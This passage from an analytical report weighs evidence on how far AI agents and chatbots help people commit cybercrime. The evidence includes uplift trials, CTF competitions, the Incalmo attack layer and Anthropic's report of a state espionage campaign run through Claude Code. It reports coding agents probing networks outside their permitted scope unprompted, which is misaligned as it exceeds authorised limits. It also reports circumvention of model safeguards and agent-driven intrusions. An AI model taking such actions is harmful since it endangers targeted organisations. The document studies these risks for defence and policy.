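Complaints fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2025, while the attacks that APWG (2026) counted rose by only about 1 per cent between 2024 and 2025. APWG counted 1,069,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2026, 10 per cent more than in the first quarter but 5 per cent fewer than the 1,130,393 that APWG (2025) reported for the second quarter of 2025. June 2026 had more attacks than any month since April 2023, so a rise may be starting, but a single month is weak evidence of one.

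However, losses rose more than elevenfold in two years. AI may have contributed by helping criminals choose richer victims or keep up a convincing conversation, which wouldn't show up in a count of attacks. But these totals don't separate AI from other causes. A few very large cases, or a change in how people classify their complaints, could also have raised the average loss.

Fraud forums provide more direct evidence of adoption. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, analysed 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from Dread, a dark-web forum, and sorted its fraud communities by stage of fraud, from technical preparation to money laundering. They found 1,102 mentions of AI between 2018 and January 2026, 62 per cent of them from the hacking community. Only 8 mentions came from the two communities for bank fraud and laundering the proceeds. These communities are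 small, but they would have produced about 52 mentions at the forum sample's average rate. Their first mentions of AI came 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release.

This pattern could mean that AI is of little help with a bank's checks or with moving stolen money, or that the people who do that work are late to adopt it. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell which is true, and add that these people may not discuss their methods on a semi-public forum.

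Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to July 2026, which allows a better test of whether slow adoption had been the main obstacle, because large numbers of forum members had begun using Claude for ordinary programming from January. Members often announced that they had finished a project with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. If slow adoption had been the main obstacle, higher incomes or new kinds of crime might have followed. Hughes and colleagues argue that coding had never limited these businesses. They also report that AI has had a far larger role in routine work, including writing phishing emails, than in hacking.

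Criminals do use AI to write phishing emails, yet the number of attacks has stayed fairly level. The bottleneck explanation therefore now looks stronger than slow adoption, at least for the volume of phishing. One possible bottleneck is access to bank accounts, which a chatbot can't supply. Scripted Sparrow, a gang in APWG's report that sends companies fake invoices for executive coaching, controls a vast network of accounts through which it can move the money.

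### The case for testing broadly

Lukošiūtė and Swanda worry that researchers study capabilities because they are interesting in theory. They cite the precedent of adversarial examples, which are images or other inputs altered slightly to make a machine-learning system misread them. An influential 2013 paper on the subject has more than 18,000 citations, over 7,700 of them in work on adversarial images. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to a striking lack of documented cases of criminals using this research's mathematical methods to cause harm. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask. Lukošiūtė and Swanda therefore advise researchers to assess likely adoption and impact before building a test.

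Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, and that a practical obstacle that keeps attackers away today may suddenly disappear. On this view, broad testing gives early warning because it shows what models can already do, and so which capabilities could become risks soonest. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework is incomplete and has probably missed important factors. But they reply that researchers have limited time and money, so they have to set priorities somehow, especially if they also want to build defences. They think the objection concerns how to match research to real risks and doesn't challenge that aim.

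The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection to the advice to assess first and test later. If the assessor wrongly predicts that attackers won't adopt a capability, nobody may build the test that would expose the mistake. In early 2025 an assessor could sensibly have given agents a low priority because they took so much skill to build, but by mid-2026 that reason had largely gone. Cheap, rough tests of many capabilities would reduce this risk, and researchers could keep the expensive studies for capabilities that attackers seem likely to adopt.

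### What would raise the estimate

Lukošiūtė and Swanda said they might become more concerned if an open-weight model without safety training scored much higher on their benchmark, because novices might then gain more than expected. Suppose a task needs five correct answers in a row and a novice can't recognise a wrong one. If the answers are independent, the novice completes the task about 5 per cent of the time with a model that is right 55 per cent of the time, and about 77 per cent of the time with one that is right 95 per cent of the time. An expert who notices errors and asks again gains much less from the same improvement.

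The models in the study date from 2024, and current ones, including open-weight models, are much stronger, but the practical obstacles have persisted. In the forum discussions up to the end of 2025, users who ran open models on their own machines found them slow, demanding on hardware and much worse than commercial ones. Ways around the commercial models' safeguards usually stopped working within days or a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards hinder novices from using AI at scale, even though determined people can get past them. This qualifies Lukošiūtė and Swanda's view of refusals, because a safeguard that can't stop a single ordinary question may still make a large operation slower and more expensive.

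Another of their conditions was that agents no longer need custom scaffolds. Ready-made coding agents now meet this condition, and RAND has repeated its trial with such agents. But up to July 2026, Hughes and colleagues found forum members using agents mainly for dull administrative work and for running automated accounts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also mentioned tools that would automate what a ransomware gang does after breaking in, especially if someone released them as open source. Forum members hardly discussed using AI to expand ransomware operations, although established gangs would have little reason to discuss their methods there.

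By Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own criteria, the risk estimate for chat assistants should be higher now than in early 2025, mainly because the assistants' answers have improved. Their assessment doesn't apply to agents, which are a separate hazard. They saw no large savings or increase in scale from a chatbot that only answered questions, but an agent that does the work itself could bring both.

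## RAND's trial with 157 people and its repeat with AI agents

Human uplift trials measure with real users how much a chatbot helps, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda could only infer for novices. RAND began such a trial in September 2025 with 157 people and three simulated attacks, and found little clear benefit from chatbots. By April 2026, AI agents could complete the same attacks almost unaided, each in less than an hour.

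### Meta's trial in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* includes an earlier trial that Meta ran with 62 of its employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest, whom Meta called novices, had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Everyone spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. Meta counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from surveying the network to gaining wider permissions.

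Novices completed 22 per cent more phases with the model and saved about nine minutes per phase. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer and saved less than two minutes. None of these differences was statistically significant, because results varied so much between people. No novice finished a whole challenge. Some novices said that the model reduced their mental effort. Experts had mixed opinions, and one complained that the model often wasted time by offering more help than necessary.

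Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice in the first may have improved their results and made the model look more useful than it was. Other effects may have made it look less useful. The second hour sometimes overlapped with participants' meetings, and some participants were reluctant to interrupt the model because they wanted the observers to have its complete output. Nobody can tell which effects were larger. Meta acknowledged them and warned that its trial could detect only large differences.

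### How RAND's trial worked

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, commissioned RAND to study attackers below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to work with AI and half without it. Random assignment spreads differences in ability and motivation roughly evenly between the groups and avoids the order problem in Meta's trial.

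Participants with AI used chatbots based on leading models of the time: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chatbots provided knowledge assistance. The control group had no AI.

The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three complete attack chains, one easier than the other two, and participants had eight hours to work on them. RAND reported results separately for novices and technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

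On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. The estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed.

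### What an insignificant result rules out

A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. A difference that doesn't meet this threshold may still be real, because the trial may have had too few people to distinguish it from chance.

If 8 of 40 novices completed a chain without AI and 15 of 40 completed it with AI, the gain would be 17.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true gains compatible with the data) would run from about −2 to 37 points, so the model might slightly hinder novices or nearly triple their completion rate. The interval excludes a gain of 60 points, so the result would be good evidence against the idea that a chatbot enables most novices to complete the chain. But even if the true gain were 17.5 points, a trial of this size would find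 a significant difference only about 42 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent would take about 100 novices in each group.

The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of four groups. If each group had 40 people and about half of the technical participants completed the chain, the 13-point difference between the two gains would have a margin of error of about 29 points. RAND calls this evidence limited, which seems right.

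The failures on the harder chains are more informative. If none of 40 people completes a chain, the true completion rate is probably below about 7 per cent. Near-universal failure is therefore fairly strong evidence that the chatbots of 2025 didn't enable such people to finish these attacks in eight hours. The chatbots may still have helped people make partial progress. A trial of this size also couldn't detect a rise in the completion rate from 1 to 2 per cent, although that would double the number of successful attacks if many people tried.

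### Early gains, speed and refusals

Novices gained the most from AI on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than improving their execution throughout. Early help adds little to the chance of completing an attack if a later stage stops nearly everyone. It could still increase the number of people who keep trying, and RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

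*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes a similar case involving one person. A computer science student with no hacking experience spent almost a year learning to solve challenges with an agent framework. The framework gave her an overview of the work and a structure to follow, which reduced the mental effort of starting. However, she was one of the paper's two authors. She also had about six years of vocational experience in operating and engineering computer systems, so a complete beginner might have had much more trouble.

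Anthropic found a different pattern in actual misuse. In 832 cases of banned accounts that it could assess thoroughly, malicious users applied AI to the later, more complex stages of their operations. The two findings are compatible, because RAND studied less-skilled people and Anthropic selected cases with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. Someone who gave up after the first few questions would probably not leave that much detail.

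The speed figures need similar care because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, they probably took longer than the stronger ones, which would make the time AI saved each person look smaller than it was. With few finishers, a handful of unusually fast or slow people could also change the ratio considerably.

Half of the participants with access to AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40 per cent of them (about 16 people, or a fifth of the AI group) needed three or more follow-ups. Ten minutes of follow-ups would use only 2 per cent of an eight-hour limit, so lost time alone probably doesn't explain the failures on the harder chains. A refusal does more damage if it makes someone abandon a promising approach, and novices are less likely to know which approaches are promising. Real attackers also risk losing their accounts, and an authorised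 study can't measure the effect of that risk.

### The repeat with Claude Code

Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. They gave it plain instructions with no meaningful knowledge of hacking and intervened only to work around hung processes. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour. Using the models cost less than $20 in total.

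| | Original trial | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Use of the model | Chatbot that advises | Agent that acts |
| Person in charge | Novice or technical participant | RAND researcher |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour for each challenge |
| Comparison group | Participants without AI | None |
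| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | The agent solved all of them |
| Active defenders | None | None |

Repeating the trial with AI agents removed most of the human labour. A participant who worked the full eight hours at $15 an hour would cost $120, six times the upper limit of the agent's bill. That bill excludes the researchers' time, the work of setting up the targets and the effort a real attacker would spend finding a victim.

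The researchers saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. At least one attempt therefore didn't start from a clean system, so its time and cost understate what a first attacker would need. On a real network, an agent may also be able to use what a previous intruder left behind if the company only partly repaired the damage, and investigators may then find it harder to work out who did what.

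Solving every challenge doesn't show that the agent would do so every time. Six successes in six independent attempts, for example, would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 61 per cent. That rate would be more than enough for many attackers, since another attempt costs only a few dollars. The risk of failure would matter more to an attacker who has one chance before the victim notices.

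### Whether novices can now do the same

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that were out of reach for novices in 2025. They also think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will very soon. The repeat supports the first claim better than the second, but it doesn't prove either, because no novice took part.

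The second RAND study used newer models, ran them as agents instead of chatbots and had a different kind of operator, so comparing the two studies can't show how much each change contributed. Researchers could separate the effects of the first two changes by running the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots. The results would help a developer decide whether to offer a strong model only as a chatbot, but they would matter much less to an attacker, who can run the new model as an agent.

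Evidence from ordinary programming suggests that whether people use an agent or a chatbot itself affects their results. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared coding agents with chatbots among 59 computer science students. Students with agents were productive but understood their code less well, and their results depended less visibly on their previous skill. They entered about 6 prompts in the first task, compared with about 12 for students with chatbots. When they had to extend the code, they needed about 7 prompts and the chatbot users about 5. A novice attacker with an agent might likewise do well until a change in the situation required understanding.

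The researchers' experience may have helped even though their prompts contained no hacking knowledge. They knew the challenges could be solved and what success would look like, and they could recognise a hung process. A novice might stop a slow process that was working or wait for hours on one that had failed. These skills are modest compared with those the harder chains required in 2025, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that a chatbot can help with installing the agent. Still, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that novices in a live hacking competition wrote poor prompts that led to errors and failures, while experts gave the AI more technical detail. Many teams had planned to collaborate with the AI but handed whole tasks to it under pressure.

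A case from June 2026 shows that a low-skilled person can use AI agents to attack real targets successfully. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that the hacker breached 14 companies while the agents did the legwork. (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.) The hacker also left serious holes in his own work. The case provides little evidence of how often novices succeed, because people who tried and failed rarely make the news. Nobody knows how many of the 14 companies the same person could have breached with free attack software instead.

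A small second randomised trial could settle the question for RAND's challenges. If 6 of 10 novices completed a hard chain with an agent and none of 10 completed it without one, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1 per cent of the time. The original trial needed far more people because any effect of chatbots was much smaller.

Even that trial would leave out the defenders. In a monitored company, a noisy agent might lose its access within minutes, and the company's staff may be using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders, but these would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. The researchers also expect practice networks without defenders to become too easy for the best models, as AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview suggest.

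The repeat does show that the operator no longer has to supply the knowledge needed to solve these challenges. I expect most motivated novices could use an agent to get a good part of the way toward compromising an unpatched, unmonitored system.

The original trial's statistically insignificant results are still good evidence about the chatbots of 2025, but they no longer indicate the limit of what a novice can do.

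### Whether beginners or experts gain more

In both Meta's trial and RAND's, novices gained more than more skilled participants. The differences are unreliable and may partly reflect the choice of task. If 90 per cent of technical participants can complete an easy chain without AI, the model can raise their success rate by at most 10 percentage points. If a chain is too hard for everyone even with AI, neither group gains anything. A model helps most when the task is slightly beyond what the person could do alone, so beginners may gain more on easy tasks and experts on hard ones.

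Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking challenges and sells security training, published a much larger comparison in March 2026. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges in a 72-hour competition in November 2025.

| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams relative to human-only teams | Speed advantage of AI teams |
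|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

On these figures, AI helped weaker teams more in the number of challenges they solved and stronger teams more in speed. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. The AI teams' advantage in solve rate was greatest on medium challenges, at 3.89 times, and smaller on very easy and hard ones. This is consistent with the idea that AI helps most with tasks slightly beyond people's own ability.

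Press accounts of the competition contradict one another. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable human-only teams. That figure comes from a press release by Hack The Box and doesn't appear in the company's report. The press release also says that AI helped lower-ranked teams solve more challenges, so "hinders" could apply only to their speed. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* correctly reports that lower-ranked teams gained the most in solve rate, but it says that AI teams were marginally slower on average across all teams that solved challenges. According to the company's report, they were 43 per cent faster, based on median times.

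The company's figures have problems too. The report says 73.3 per cent of AI teams solved at least one challenge, but 87 of 120 is 72.5 per cent. More importantly, it compares solve rates of 27 and 16 per cent among teams that completed at least one challenge, whereas the press release attributes the 16 per cent to "top human-only teams". If the report is right, leaving out the teams that solved nothing would alone reduce the AI teams' advantage from 3.2 times to about 2. The further drop to about 1.7, the ratio of 27 to 16, probably comes from a different way of averaging, because the 3.2 is an average of the ratios for each challenge. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, and some of them may hardly have tried.

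Hack The Box also didn't measure skill separately from results. It sorted teams by competition rank and treated the ranks as career stages, from beginner to elite. The top 5 per cent of AI teams is only six teams. A high rank also doesn't necessarily mean that skilled people were solving the challenges. *Neurogrid CTF*, by the entrant 0ca (2025), describes an agent that finished fifth and found 38 of 45 flags. 0ca solved nothing by hand, and only started the agent, watched it and prompted it to try something else when it gave up.

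Teams also chose whether to enter with AI, so the two groups may have differed in experience and commitment. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a later competition had agent accounts, but accepts that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results. Comparing the two groups usefully describes one competition, but it can't show how much a given beginner or expert would gain from an agent.

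### Experienced testers with an agent

A controlled study from November 2026, *Beyond Automation*, gives better evidence about experienced people. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. They matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair access to Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to test an unfamiliar network with an outer zone and three internal networks behind a firewall. Security experts scored each valid finding from 1 to 8 points by severity.

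| | With the agent | Without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Reached an internal system | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would very rarely happen by chance. Yu and colleagues found a clear effect with about a quarter as many participants as RAND because the agent's effect was large, the matching removed some of the variation between people, and a score made up of many findings carries more information than whether someone completed a chain. The study included no novices, so it can't show whether they gain more than experienced people, but it does show that experienced people can gain a great deal.

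The same agent working alone scored above the average of either group, but it never got past the outer zone. It stayed on one application and found many weaknesses there, none of which led further into the network. This was a single run, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was not the strongest model available, so a better one might have got through. The result still limits how far RAND's repeat can be generalised, because an agent that solves a set of challenges with plain instructions may need someone to redirect it on a larger network.

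Most of that help was deciding where to look next. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 interventions, with a median of 44 per person, and nearly half of them specified a target, method or next step. One participant asked for a broader search after the model's output indicated that it had run out of approaches, and the agent then reached internal systems. Another participant accepted a similar assessment and stopped.

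People who intervened more often tended to score higher, but this doesn't prove that intervening raised their scores, since someone making progress also has more decisions to make. Two participants each used about 500 million tokens. One intervened 14 times and scored 12 points, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. A third participant scored 126 with 27 interventions, so judgement probably matters more than how often people intervene.

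Each participant earned 1,000 yuan, or about $150, and the extra charges for the model came to about 5 per cent of that, or roughly $7.50 a person. The participants' time therefore cost more than the model. Computing can still be a constraint in regular work. In a survey by Yu and colleagues of 159 testers who use language models, 47.8 per cent named limits on resources and service, a category that includes token costs, usage quotas and slow responses.

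Yu and colleagues chose a model that would support authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions, so their results include little of the delay that refusals caused RAND's participants. Attackers face a similar choice and may have to accept a weaker model to get fewer refusals.

Checking the findings also took work. Reviewers rejected 25.5 per cent of the findings reported by people with the agent and about 19 per cent of those reported by people without AI. The rates are fairly close, but the AI group reported almost three times as many findings, so there was much more to check. A criminal can skip the report but still loses time by acting on a false result.

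People who used the agent also made 505 attempts to test systems outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 by people without AI, although four participants accounted for 87 per cent of the 505. In some cases the agent found another network and began testing it without being told to. An attacker has no permitted scope, but unnecessary probing gives defenders more chances to notice the intrusion.

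## The Incalmo experiment with a tool layer between model and network

Yu and colleagues found that an agent could get stuck unless a person redirected it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic had tackled a similar failure in 2025 with software instead of a person. Their toolkit, Incalmo, let a language model plan an attack in broad terms and turned the plans into commands. With Incalmo, models that had achieved almost nothing on simulated company networks broke into most of them.

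### Results with and without the layer

The researchers began with ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. One was modeled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, in which intruders obtained data on about 147 million people, according to CIO Dive. Another was modeled on the attack on the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline. The model had to break in, move between computers and reach the valuable data or machines. The attacks relied on publicly known vulnerabilities, and nobody defended the networks. The researchers told the model about the toolkit, the scenario and the goal, then left it to work alone.

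Anthropic's June 2025 summary covers six models. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. Without it, no model completed an attack, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 obtained anything, a single file from one network.

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 40 networks. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 five attempts at each network with the layer and five without it, each limited to 75 minutes. Without the layer, the model wrote its own commands but still had some specialist help, because it followed instructions that the researchers had prepared with an expert at a leading AI developer.

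| | All critical assets | Some critical assets | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks, with the layer | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ten networks, without it | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Forty networks, with the layer | 9 | 28 | 3 |
| Forty networks, without it | 0 | 3 | 37 |

The ten-network figures combine several models, while the forty-network figures are for Sonnet 4 alone, so the drop in full successes from a half to less than a quarter doesn't mean that the layer got worse. Singer and colleagues counted a full success when the model obtained every asset over five attempts combined, so it may never have taken everything in a single attack. Sometimes the model took one asset and stopped, although it could have taken more.

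An attack that partly succeeds can still do serious harm, since a thief who wants customer records may need only one database. With the layer, Sonnet 4 obtained at least one asset in all five attempts on 28 of the 40 networks. Without it, the model did so on none and never obtained more than 24 per cent of the assets.

The tool layer mattered more than model size. On ten of the networks, small models with the layer succeeded at least partly on nine, while large models without it did so on two. In the Equifax simulation, Sonnet 4 took one file without the layer, while Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, took data from every database with it.

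Unaided models mostly failed at execution, carrying out only 1 to 30 per cent of the necessary tasks correctly, depending on the model. On three networks, Singer and colleagues had Sonnet 3.5 do all the execution that the layer normally handled, and it failed on all three.

MITRE's Caldera, an existing tool with a library of more than 1,000 actions but no language model, also failed on the ten networks. This result is more favourable to the model than MITRE's comparison with BloodHound, in which the conventional tool did better, because here neither the model nor the specialist software was enough alone.

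### What the layer cost and who could reuse it

An attempt with Incalmo cost at most about $15 in model charges, and successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes. These figures exclude the work of people who knew how intrusions proceed and turned that knowledge into reliable software. Running costs in other studies also leave out development work. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) report in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that some versions of their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester, but the $18 doesn't cover building ARTEMIS.

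Such a layer only has to be built once, so it matters who can get a copy. Singer and colleagues published their code, which means anyone can get it without having their skills. They justified publication by arguing that similar tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers, and they informed leading AI developers of their results.

However, a copy of Incalmo may be of little use on a different network. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with the experiment's scenarios in mind and that threatening real networks would require new ones. Brian Singer, who led the project, told Cybersecurity Dive that it was "unclear how well Incalmo generalizes to other networks".

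With permission, Lin and colleagues compared ten professionals and several AI agents, including Incalmo, on a research university's live network of about 8,000 computers. Incalmo stalled while still surveying the network and found nothing, which they attribute to its rigid structure. They were testing a rival scaffold of their own and didn't set out to adapt Incalmo, so the result is weak evidence of what it could have done after a few weeks of further engineering. But it does suggest that an attacker would have had to do that engineering.

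Adapting a tool layer to new targets can cost more than building it. Suppose a layer takes $150,000 of labour to build, each attempt costs $15 to run, and one target in ten needs $5,000 of new engineering. Over 1,000 attempts, building the layer adds $150 to the average cost and adapting it adds $500. An attacker with a free copy would save the $150 but still pay an average of $515 per attempt, nearly all of it for skilled labour. A novice who couldn't do that work or pay for it would be limited to targets the layer could handle without changes.

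### How the choice of scaffold biases an estimate

Sonnet 4 succeeded at least partly on 7.5 per cent of the 40 networks without the layer and on 92.5 per cent with it. A developer that treated 50 per cent as a warning sign would reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on whether its testers used the layer.

The lower figure understates what a well-resourced group could achieve. Such a group can hire specialists, try several designs and keep the best, and the state-sponsored group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 built its own automation. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, raised an agent's score on a set of capture-the-flag challenges by more than 40 per cent relative to its starting score, using eight hours of computing on one type of data-centre chip. Even at $5 an hour,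 that would cost only $40, though someone has to know how to use the time. AISI and Irregular also found that models solved more tasks when testers gave them larger budgets, so a model that fails under one tester's settings may succeed under others.

The higher figure overstates what a novice could achieve, unless the novice has a comparable layer and a target that suits it. Rodriguez and colleagues place Incalmo among the more complex scaffolds in research that aims to measure the upper limit of models' abilities. That limit is useful to a government worried about capable states, but it is a poor guide to what an amateur will do soon. The same team made both the layer and the networks, so even that team may score below 92.5 per cent on other networks.

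Specialist software doesn't always raise a model's score. On the university network, GPT-5 found nothing with Incalmo but outscored two of the ten professionals with Codex, an ordinary coding agent. It outscored five with ARTEMIS and came last among the ranked participants with CyAgent, a simpler research scaffold. Each combination ran only once, so some of these differences may be due to luck.

In the same study, GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent of a set of capture-the-flag challenges with the ARTEMIS scaffold and 45.9 per cent with the CyAgent scaffold, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. ARTEMIS helps a model organise long work, which a short challenge hardly requires. Someone who compared the two scaffolds only on such challenges might conclude that the choice didn't matter, and then badly misjudge what the model could do on a large network.

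Singer and colleagues estimated that running nine systems with ten models on all 40 networks, five times each, could cost $270,000 and take 937 days. A cheaper option would be to test each model in a plain agent and in one strong specialist scaffold, and to state who could obtain the specialist one. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ask developers of specialist systems to report how a plain coding agent performs with the same model, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the system or a newer model produced the gain.

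### Whether custom engineering still matters

By September 2025, Anthropic had stopped using Incalmo in its own tests on these networks because its models had improved. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the models instead worked from a plain command line on a machine with standard security tools. At least one model obtained a critical asset on four networks, and no model did on five others. Anthropic called the five failures a critical gap, but expected specialist harnesses to "become less necessary" as models improved.

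Anthropic later reported that Sonnet 4.5 completed the Equifax simulation without the layer in two of five attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. If it were 40 per cent, an attacker with three independent attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts can therefore partly replace the work of engineering a tool layer, but only if the failed ones don't alert anyone.

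In 2026, RAND's researchers solved their challenges with an ordinary coding agent, and Dhakal and colleagues measured how well such agents performed without specialist software. They ran three agents with GPT-5 on 104 web-application challenges, twice each. Codex solved 70 challenges on each pass and 81 on at least one. The other two solved between 46 and 58 per pass, so the choice of scaffold matters even among general-purpose ones. Adding security instructions didn't improve Codex's score. Purpose-built systems might still help, but newer models substantially raised the score of the same plain agent. Because each challenge involves only one application, these results provide little evidence about long attacks across a network.

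In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested a version of CAI on the platform that Singer and colleagues had built. CAI, an open-source security scaffold, had failed in Singer and colleagues' tests. This time it captured 67 of 164 flags across eight scenarios and solved all the small and medium-sized scenarios. The scenarios differed from those in the earlier tests, so the two results don't give a rate of improvement. Stronger models have since gone further on other networks. In the spring of 2026, AISI reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's simulated networks.

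Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also added defenders, which the original experiment lacked. On two networks where the attacking agent had captured every flag, it captured none once AI agents defended the machines in the most effective arrangement tested. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which has its own defensive model, so it would be good to see others repeat the result. Even so, a layer that guarantees success on an undefended network could help very little on a defended one.

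A strong model can probably now break into a small, undefended network with known weaknesses without a custom layer. The layer may still affect how reliably the model works, how many targets it can handle and how long it goes unnoticed. In June 2026, Anthropic still expected scaffolds to distinguish dangerous actors from others. By September, according to CyberScoop, Anthropic reported that a hacktivist, a loose set of criminals and a state spy had each run campaigns that a year earlier "would have required many skilled operators and specialist knowledge".

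Models may also be reducing the engineering work required. Anthropic (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation with an AI-assisted workflow that rebuilt its tools whenever security products detected them, a task that would once have taken developers' time. If models can also build and repair such software for less skilled groups, a group with an expert-built layer may keep its advantage only until the next generation of models.

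## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of its agent Claude Code. The users had put a layer of automation between the model and a set of hacking tools, much as Singer and colleagues had done with Incalmo, but they were attacking real organisations. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banned the accounts and warned the organisations affected. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, describes the case and labels the group GTG-1002.

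The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by stating that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but 30 is the approximate number of targets. If a handful means four or five, the group got into about one target in seven. The true number of intrusions could be higher, because Anthropic counted only those it could validate.

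Anthropic has "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that its targets matched the likely aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop work for a Chinese holiday. Klein said the company had further evidence that it couldn't disclose. The working hours are weak evidence by themselves, since anyone who wanted to look Chinese could imitate them. The overlaps with earlier groups would be stronger evidence, but outsiders can't check them.

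Some experts thought it odd that Chinese spies would use an American company's model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, pointed out that a state group could have avoided Anthropic's monitoring by using a private model, and suggested that the group may have wanted Anthropic to catch it, as a message to Washington. Later cases make the choice look less strange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian state operation and a Chinese-speaking espionage group that also relied on Claude. State groups may accept the risk of losing their accounts in return for a better model.

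### What the model did and where people decided

According to Anthropic, the model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the steps with the most serious consequences.

| Stage | The model's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations and started the work |
| Surveying the target | Mapped systems and looked for weaknesses, on several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
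| Breaking in | Prepared, tested and carried out the attack | Approved the move from survey to attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and worked out what they opened | Approved their use, particularly on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

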